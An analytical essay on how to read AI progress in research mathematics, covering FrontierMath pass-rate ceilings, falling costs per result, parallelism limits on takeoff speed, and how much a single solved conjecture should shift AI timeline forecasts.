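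Useful progress can continue after a curve flattens near 100%. METR suggests counting the "nines" of reliability in such cases, since a rise from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but cuts failures tenfold. This hardly matters for proving a theorem, where one correct proof is enough, but it matters a great deal in a long project where every step has to work. If a project has 50 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the whole project's chance of success from 0.5% to 61%.

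### A ceiling measured in 2025

FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers, provides a historical test of such ceilings. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers.

| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
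| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

With each doubling of the number of attempts, the gain in the share of problems GPT-5 solved shrank by about one point. If the share had grown with the logarithm of the number of attempts, every doubling would have added the same amount, and GPT-5 would eventually have solved everything. Continuing the observed pattern leaves a single further gain of half a point, so Epoch AI put the ceiling below 50%. The ceiling is nearly the same if each gain is instead 70% of the one before, roughly like the last one in the table, because all further doublings together then add about 3.5 points.

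Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it still solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that a large share of the unsolved problems needed only a few dozen more tries, though it doesn't prove that the ten were impossible for GPT-5.

Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 95 others from several developers' models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most models solved the same problems, and the 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one that no other run did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it alone could search the web. To estimate a ceiling for the whole pool, Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models, for a total of 70%. It described this last estimate as guesswork.

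The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved. The pooled study did not include Tier 4, so its results can't be compared directly with these scores. But a model that solves almost all of the hardest problems can presumably solve well over 70% of the easier ones.

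Astra's score does not refute the study's claim, which was about the models of its day. But it does show that a ceiling measured on one generation of models is a poor guide to what the next can do. GPT-5 had failed on some problems 132 times in a row, and a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that progress on the benchmark would soon slow. Within a year, newer models had solved almost all the problems in its hardest tier.

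The problems also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The 2025 study had allowed for errors in 10%. A model can't solve a problem with a wrong answer key, however many attempts it makes, so such problems limit the pass rate regardless of the model's ability. In the pooled runs, 125 of the 290 problems remained unsolved, close to the 122 or so that would contain errors at a rate of 42%. The unsolved problems and the faulty ones are not necessarily the same, because an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. But faulty problems may explain a good part of the ceiling, and removing them must have contributed to the later scores.

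Epoch AI had also suggested how to interpret future progress. Gains mainly on problems that some run had already solved would mean that new models were more reliable, while gains on problems that no run had solved would mean that they could do new things. McFadyen and colleagues later found both kinds of gain on a small sample of FrontierMath problems.

### Ord's argument for slower progress

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on logarithmic axes, expects progress that relies on test-time compute to be slow. His argument starts from the fact that equal gains on such an axis cost exponentially more. If developers get most of their gains by letting models think longer, they have to keep multiplying their spending to make steady progress. They also pay the higher cost every time someone uses the model at that level, whereas they can spread the one-off cost of training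 over all later use.

By late 2025, Ord thought that developers were running out of alternatives to longer thinking, and that scaling up the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had stalled. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. He thinks it helped mostly by making longer reasoning productive, and estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores only about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time. That was worthwhile while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, but not once it used as much as the rest of training. Progress would then depend on thinking time, and advanced AI would arrive later than earlier trends suggested.

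Ord's main example was OpenAI's model o3. In December 2024 it scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, roughly a thousand times the $3 it would cost to have an untrained person solve one. Epoch AI estimated at the time that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 and the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.4. Together these lower costs by a factor of about 4 a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. Ord concluded that OpenAI had shown early what would be affordable in 2030, though he stressed that the figures were uncertain.

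In fact, it took about 14 months. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified the score. The cost per puzzle had fallen by a factor of nearly 6,000, and the score had risen.

Part of the explanation is that o3's expensive setting was far along a flattening curve. A cheaper setting had already scored 76% with roughly a hundredth of the compute. A new model whose curve levels off only a little higher can reach 88% while that curve is still steep, at a tiny fraction of the price. Ord had written that a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be a much better sign of progress than a curve that only shifts to the left, but his five-year estimate assumed only a steady leftward shift.

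This estimate was wrong, but that doesn't refute the rest of his argument, because the estimate was for the price of repeating an old result and the argument is mainly about the price of getting the next one.

### How fast does a result get cheaper?

Brown is much more optimistic about the cost of repeating a result. On No Priors, he said that the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture drops "by, like, 10 or a 100 x" with each model release, and by more in some cases. He was speaking offhand, gave no data and works for a company that sells the models.

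METR cites two studies of prices that bear on both views. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of using language models had fallen "rapidly but unequally across tasks". In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech conclude that a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure".

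So Brown can be right about old results and Ord about new ones. OpenAI's releases this autumn fit this pattern. Its Navier–Stokes result cost an estimated $6.5 million, and a typical result in October cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. Spending on the most difficult results matters more for forecasting when AI will first do a job at any price, while the rate at which a known result gets cheaper matters more for forecasting when AI will do the job for less than a salary.

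The exact rate makes a large difference. The next table starts from $100,000, the top of Brown's guess for the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5.

| Fall in cost with each release | After one release | After two | After three | Releases needed to reach $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 | 10 |
| 3 times | $33,300 | $11,100 | $3,700 | 7 |
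| 10 times | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | 3 |
| 100 times | $1,000 | $10 | $0.10 | 2 |

If there is a release every two or three months and each one cuts the cost tenfold, the cost would reach $100 in six to nine months. If each release halves the cost, reaching $100 would take 20 to 30 months. At the fourfold annual decline in Ord's example, the cost would still be about $35,000 after nine months.

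A few of the cases allow direct comparisons, and most suggest a two- to tenfold reduction in the budget needed for the same result. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on known theorems with a little over a third of the budget. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open is equivalent to about a threefold increase in budget, although the lead could be due to chance. In the First Proof project, OpenAI's models solved problems for about $23 each in one round and $5 each in the next, but the problems had changed. Even the cost of solving ARC-AGI fell by a factor of only three to six per release, if releases came every two or three months.

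First Proof also shows how much the measured pace of progress depends on the comparison. In the second round, an elaborate harness solved seven problems for $3,200. In the third, Astra solved seven for $36. The cost of solving seven problems thus fell by a factor of 89, partly because Astra did not need the harness.

A simple model from Epoch AI explains why prices might fall fastest on the hardest problems. If a problem has k steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability q^k. With ten steps and q = 50%, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A new system that gets each step right 63% of the time succeeds ten times as often, and one with q = 79% nearly a hundred times as often. On a two-step problem, the same improvement from 50% to 63% makes success only 1.6 times as likely. Brown's range is therefore believable for a problem at the edge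 of a system's ability, as the unit distance conjecture was for GPT-5.5, but it is probably too high for most tasks.

Such a fall could not continue for long either. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so a solution costs $100,000 on average. After three tenfold improvements in the success rate, every attempt would succeed and a solution would cost $100. Only shorter attempts or cheaper tokens could then lower the cost further.

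At a constant budget, each tenfold fall in cost would raise the pass rate on OEIS Open by 10 percentage points, so costs that fall by a factor of 4 a year would add about 6 points a year. If costs fell by a factor of 3 with every release, the gain would be about 19 to 29 points a year. Both estimates assume that the pass rate keeps rising in a straight line with the logarithm of cost, and that new models only shift that line to the left. They also apply to a list of mostly neglected conjectures. No similar estimate can be made for the four models that scored zero on Bloom's list.

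Such estimates probably miss some progress, because METR thinks that newer models typically help most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. The cost of reaching a fixed score would capture all the progress if new models only made everything cheaper by the same factor. Astra spent an average of $211 on each proof of problem 126. If a model could not have proved it at any price, no finite factor can describe the fall in cost. That may be true of the other four models, but one failed attempt each is not enough to tell.

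### Time as a bottleneck

Long attempts take time as well as money. Brown considers this a reason to doubt an overnight takeoff, in which a model discovers how to make itself smarter, the smarter model immediately finds further improvements, and AI far surpasses people almost at once. He argues that models do their best work only after long thinking, so every round of improvement has to wait for the thinking to finish.

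In FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra's 14 successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours each, with an average of about 20. Together they took 287 hours and cost $4,566, or about $16 an hour. At that rate, a single attempt with a budget of $100,000 would run for about 260 days.

Several new models would come out before the attempt finished. If the next one were three months away and cut both the cost and the time tenfold, a researcher who waited for it would have the answer in less than four months. Waiting would be faster even if the new model only halved both. Very long single attempts therefore make little sense while models improve this quickly.

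Running many agents at once can shorten the time a problem takes. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent up to 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and one agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century. Searches made up of independent attempts are even easier to speed up, because with enough chips all the attempts can run at the same time.

Parallel work helps less when one step depends on the result of another. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and N agents divide up the rest perfectly, they finish it faster by a factor of

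1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With s = 5%, 10,000 agents are only about 20 times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster. Brown makes the same point about research at OpenAI, where speeding up some tasks a hundredfold leaves people waiting for the others. AI research probably has a larger sequential share than a search for a proof, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Training runs also take time, no matter how many agents are available.

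The sequential share can change too. Faster chips shorten every step, and a better model may need fewer steps. Brown also thinks that agents have barely begun to share knowledge and build on one another's work, as people have done for thousands of years. He expects the bottlenecks to shrink one after another, which he calls a gradual takeoff, though he adds that progress is already very fast.

His argument therefore counts against a takeoff within hours, but much less against one within months. If 5% of a year-long research project has to happen in sequence, enough agents could finish it in about 18 days, and twenty such projects, each building on the last, would take about a year.

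## Whether one solved problem should move a timeline forecast

Most people who follow AI hear that a model has solved a famous problem but never see a curve of pass rates, so they have to decide from that one result whether to expect advanced AI sooner.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. By Bayes' rule, news that AI has solved an open problem should multiply their odds on fast improvement by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that news if AI is improving quickly divided by its probability if AI is improving slowly. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however impressive the theorem is.

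### Two worlds and 700 problems

Suppose a developer gives a model one attempt at each of 700 open problems. The model solves each problem with probability 1% in the fast world and 0.1% in the slow world. The developer then announces only that the model solved at least one. The probability of solving at least one is 99.9% in the fast world (1 − 0.99^700) and 50.4% in the slow world (1 − 0.999^700). That result is about twice as likely in the fast world, so a forecaster who gave the fast world a 30% chance should now give it 46%.

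If the developer reports exactly k solutions instead, the likelihood ratio is

10^k × (0.99/0.999)^(700 − k).

Each success multiplies the odds on the fast world by ten, and each failure lowers them by 0.9%. Seven successes and 693 failures favour the fast world by nearly 19,000 to 1, while one success and 699 failures favour the slow world by 56 to 1. A forecaster therefore can't tell which world a solved problem supports without knowing how many of the 700 were solved.

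The number of attempts matters just as much. The next table shows how much evidence "at least one success" provides for different numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, fast world | Chance, slow world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.7 |
| 700 | 99.9% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

A ratio of 19,000 to 1 isn't reliable in practice, because forecasters don't know exactly what success rate each world would produce. Pass rates depend heavily on the list of problems, as Epoch AI's two benchmarks showed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, even in the slow world, the developer happened to pick an easy list with a 1% rate. Seven successes are then at least a twentieth as probable in the slow world as in the fast one, so the ratio can't exceed 20 to 1.

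A timeline forecast is about something other than mathematics, so a solved problem affects it only indirectly. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of automated AI research by 2030 in the fast world and 30% in the slow one. With a 30% chance of being in the fast world, the overall chance is 36%. Hearing that a model solved at least one of 700 problems raises it to 39%. Even certainty of being in the fast world would raise it only to 50%. Much of the disagreement about solved problems is about the gap between 50% and 30%, which depends on how much progress in mathematics has to do with progress elsewhere.

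### What the announcements leave out

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, discussed the quality of this evidence in a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The Simons Foundation page *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) has a video of the lecture, and *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) sets out the argument in writing.

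He starts with a template for claims about what AI can do: some AI tools will soon, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. The claim can be weak or very strong, depending on how people fill in each "some". There is plenty of data, but he writes that most of it has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Developers announce successes and not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts, the compute, the amount of human help, and how far earlier literature had already covered the problem.

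If a developer hides failures, the forecaster doesn't know which row of the table applies, and the likelihood ratio could be anything from 1 to 10. Hiding the number of attempts has the same effect, because 4,000 attempts at one problem are as likely to produce a lucky success as one attempt at each of 4,000 equally hard problems. Human help makes success more likely in both worlds. If a good hint raises the chance of success to 60% in the fast world and 40% in the slow one, the ratio is only 1.5.

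When the solution is already in the training data, a model in either world can reproduce it, so the ratio is close to 1. Many cases are intermediate. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from copying a known proof to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and they say it can be hard to place a given solution on it. Liu reports a dispute of this kind over the ten results OpenAI released in August, in which researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

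Adamczewski and Bloom also complain that developers don't compare different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when AI first became able to prove a given result. That date matters a great deal for timelines, which depend on the speed of progress. If a model from six months earlier could also have solved the problem, the result reflects older progress that nobody had noticed. This may be the case with GPT-5.5 and the unit distance conjecture.

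For the rest of the essay, Tao assumes that a reasonably strong version of the claim is true and asks what mathematicians should do about it, so the points above don't mean he thinks AI is weak at mathematics. He also praises First Proof for testing models under controlled conditions, and complains that people confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be.

### Thirteen of 700 Erdős problems

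A developer can publish the number of problems it attempted and still leave readers unsure which ones it solved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the results in unusual detail in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, partly on Tao's advice.

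Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary prose and has its own verifier, which passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 correct answers to the questions he meant to ask.

Aletheia found solutions to five of the 13 in published papers. It solved three more itself, but people later found that someone else had solved them first. Only the other five solutions appeared to be new, and three of those settled just one part of a multi-part problem. The next table puts these counts into the formula from the example.

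| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 20 billion to 1 for the fast world |
| A new solution to at least part of a problem | 5 | 0.7% | 186 to 1 for the fast world |
| A new and complete solution | 2 | 0.3% | 5.5 to 1 for the slow world |

All three rows describe the same week of work by the same agent. The example's rates were for solving open problems, so the 13 doesn't belong in the formula, but a reader who sees "13 of 700 open problems" would naturally put it there.

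The number of new solutions also fell from nine to five as Feng and colleagues searched the literature and asked outside experts. Liu, writing in November, credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions. Feng and colleagues found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős's. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had also discovered the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed too minor. They think the problems were open because they were obscure, and that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

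Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught any of this. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, stresses that a checked proof doesn't show that the result is new. A forecaster who hears of a new solution to an obscure problem should therefore expect it to be less novel than first claimed. This is less likely with famous problems, because many experts would know if somebody had already solved them.

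Aletheia's figures may also undercount its successes. Its verifier rejected its answers to 488 problems, and the mathematicians did not check whether any of those answers were correct.

### Reasons to update

One success proves that an ability exists. Adamczewski and Bloom say GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on their benchmark establish that a current system can resolve open problems of real interest on its own. They call the earlier solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment".

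A single genuine success refutes the view that language models cannot do original mathematics at all, because under that view a success has zero probability. This holds no matter how many failures the developer hid. Suppose a forecaster gave this sceptical view a 20% chance, the slow world 50% and the fast world 30%. After the news that a model solved at least one of the 700 problems, the probability of the fast world rises to 54%. Ruling out the sceptical view would by itself raise it to 37.5%, which is about a third of the total rise. A forecaster can rule that view out only once, so one who already accepted in May that models can solve open problems learns nothing more about whether they can from another solved problem in November.

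Supporters of a larger update can also point out that OpenAI used a general-purpose model. A system such as AlphaProof, which only proves theorems in Lean, could solve a hundred conjectures without bringing automated AI research much closer. If the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture also writes software and plans experiments, it may well get better at those tasks as it gets better at mathematics. Mint gives a popular version of this argument when it asks whether AI that can master mathematics will eventually take over everyone else's work.

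The same article reports that companies used mathematics to train their models, which suits training because answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. A general-purpose model can therefore be much better at whatever its developer trained it on most. The failed research papers and uncertain "taste" results suggest that ability in mathematics carries over only partly to other work. Because the model is general-purpose, a forecaster still has reason to make the gap between 50% and 30% in the example wider than it would be for AlphaProof, but that fact alone doesn't determine how wide.

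AI has progressed faster than some researchers expected. According to Mint, OpenAI's researchers celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on a set of school word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says he would have called the next five years of progress crazy had he heard it described then. He thinks people are bad at grasping exponential growth, even inside OpenAI. Scott Aaronson says that things happen faster than you expect "even when you update on the last thing happening faster than you expected". In August 2026, Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist married to Aaronson, suggested to a colleague that AI might one day solve the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for more than a decade. He thought she was joking. Two months later, OpenAI released a set of papers that included a claimed solution.

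Taken literally, Aaronson's remark describes a forecasting error. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. A forecaster whose surprises all go the same way should move their forecasts further than the latest result alone would justify. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, sees such a pattern. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

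Still, stories like Moshkovitz's are a selected sample, because people tend to forget the colleague who doubted that AI would solve a problem and was right. Systematic comparisons are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which no model scored as high as forecasters expected. Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their minds much over this, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems, so the shortfall may have been partly chance.

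It adds that individual forecasters might need to update their timelines. People who expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Forecasters who underestimated past progress therefore have good reason to update, but someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would solve famous conjectures in 2026 does not have that reason.

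### Reasons for caution

Tao's complaint that failures go unreported is the most general reason for caution. The unit distance conjecture is a clear example, because OpenAI measured a pass rate on it only after its model had found a proof. Published failures on famous problems are rare, but Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the attempt, the model raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

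The proof followed in November. A success is more informative when we also know the date of an earlier failure on the same problem. But the three months between them don't measure the model's progress alone, because the proof was a collaboration with Alpöge.

Selection is also a weaker objection when somebody else fixed the list of problems long ago. The Millennium problems date from 2000, and Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven a few years later. Of the remaining six, AI systems have helped solve the Riemann hypothesis and produced a Lean proof for the forced version of Navier–Stokes.

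Even in the fast world of the example, with a 1% chance per problem, the chance of solving two or more out of six is only 0.15%. A forecaster who had considered only those two worlds should conclude that both rates were too low for an effort of this kind. The example assumed one attempt per problem, but the developers spent an estimated $6.5 million on Navier–Stokes and had an expert working on the Riemann hypothesis. These two results are much better evidence of what AI can do with a large budget or expert help than of what it will do routinely.

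Another objection, which Understanding AI made in May, is that the unit distance result was a disproof that used known tools. Understanding AI compares it with the work of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions to optimisation problems step by step. In the example's terms, a slow world would also occasionally produce a clever counterexample. Gowers's relief on learning that the result was a disproof follows the same logic.

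The next famous result also fitted the objection. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map given by polynomial formulas changes small volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another such map can reverse it. Liu reports that in July Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. It meets the volume condition but sends different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. A proof assistant confirmed this within a day. Experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

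The objection has become much weaker since then. Only about a fifth of OpenAI's October results are counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis needed a proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters that no human yet fully understands that proof, so it is too early to say how much of it relies on known tools and how much on new ideas.

Mathematics is also much easier to check than most office work, which is a good reason not to extend the results to every kind of job. That reason is weaker for software, where running and testing a program catches many mistakes. A solved conjecture should therefore move a forecast of when AI will write most code more than a forecast of when AI will choose its own research questions.

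Uneven abilities raise a similar problem because they are easy to misjudge. When OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, expected it to easily win gold at the IMO. A few months later, an employee of the European AI Office described his alarm at the result in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. By then he could use o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI said had scored 32% with a coding tool, but as far as he knew, it couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem. He thought the main reason was that FrontierMath problems require a number or another short answer, which rewards knowledge and careful calculation, while IMO problems require proofs.

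He concluded that he and Glazer had over-updated, and he was probably right about o3. But Liu records that in July 2025 another OpenAI model solved five of that year's six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists graded its proofs for OpenAI, and a Google DeepMind system got the same score with official certification. Glazer had been wrong about o3 but right about where the field would be seven months after its announcement. Someone who shortened their timeline for AI mathematics when o3 was announced, then fully reversed the change after trying o3-mini, would have done worse than someone who kept it.

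Tao gives a more general reason to expect unevenness. People who solve a hard problem usually also develop new methods, train students and deepen their understanding, so solved problems used to be a fair measure of all of these. That may no longer be true once companies optimise for solved problems. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and notes that AI companies have a financial interest in achievements that are easy to quote. For example, Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in the week of its stock market debut. The timing doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but a forecaster should expect companies to put more effort into such problems than into equally useful work that makes no headlines.

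Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's view that finding the right statement of a lemma is often much harder than proving it. Jiang and colleagues also treat a high benchmark score, a completed formalisation and a solved research problem as different achievements, not as steps on a single scale. A forecaster who treats a solved conjecture as one step short of an automated researcher is assuming that such a scale exists.

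Finally, a result that people already expected should change their forecasts very little. Understanding AI described the unit distance result as the next step on a familiar path, from models that struggled with arithmetic three years earlier, through high school competitions in 2025, to small contributions to research in January 2026. Suppose a forecaster had given a result of this kind a 95% chance by the end of 2026 in the fast world and 80% in the slow one. Its arrival favors the fast world by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 to 1. If the year had ended without one, the ratio would have been 4 to 1 for the slow world, so a forecaster can't ignore expected results altogether.

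This is a good argument for people who expected the result, but it is easy to misuse because almost any result can look like the next step in hindsight. Moshkovitz's colleague could not honestly make that argument about the Unique Games Conjecture.

### What forecasters did

Gowers is the clearest public example of someone revising a forecast over a single result. He changed his outlook overnight and took back much of the change the next morning. According to Understanding AI, he also guessed in a footnote that AI would soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions. Aaronson, too, cited the mathematics when he revised his outlook this autumn and said he felt that a proof that P differs from NP might be near. But both revisions concern the future of mathematics, and neither includes a date for automated research or general AI.

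Forecasters who give dates mostly base them on other evidence. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues maintain, predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original model based its prediction on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The August update added evidence about how much AI speeds up programmers and about AI companies' revenue.

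Its timelines "got slightly shorter", and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them. The update came out after the unit distance and Jacobian results, but that timing doesn't show that they influenced it. The summary attributes the greater confidence to better modelling and evidence. In a model with these inputs, a solved conjecture can affect the date only indirectly, if the progress behind it also shows up in coding, productivity or sales.

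The sources for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* suggest the same conclusion. They include Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, METR's time horizons, the growth of computing capacity, and an essay titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. It makes sense that a productivity gain inside an AI company would count for more than a theorem, because the gain would itself speed up AI research, whereas a theorem is only a sign of an ability that might.

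Expert surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. For the experts, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and proving a theorem is little evidence of ability in most of those occupations. The panel answered in April and May, so most or all of the responses came before OpenAI's announcement of 20 May.

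On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later instead. Between November 2025 and July 2026, a period that included the unit distance and Jacobian results, it went from November 2027 to August 2028. At first sight, the forecasters seem to have seen AI solve famous problems and concluded that general AI was further away.

A simpler explanation is that time passed and the event didn't happen. The Metaculus median was 24 months away in November 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. Someone who gives an event the same 2.8% chance every month always has an even chance of seeing it within two years. After eight months without the event, that person's median date is eight months later, even if they have learned nothing new about AI. This accounts for eight of the nine months by which the Metaculus date moved. The remaining month is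 too small to attribute to anything, especially as different people may have been forecasting at the two dates.

A forecaster who saw no acceleration would be expected to keep the wait steady, but one who thought the spring and summer results pointed to faster AI progress should have shortened it. Either the Metaculus forecasters as a group didn't think so, or other news offset the results, or they thought the results had little bearing on the question. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the question depends on a fixed set of tests whose mathematics is at the level of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. All the dated forecasts here, from Metaculus, AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute, were also made before September, so they can't show what forecasters made of Navier–Stokes, the October release or the Riemann hypothesis.
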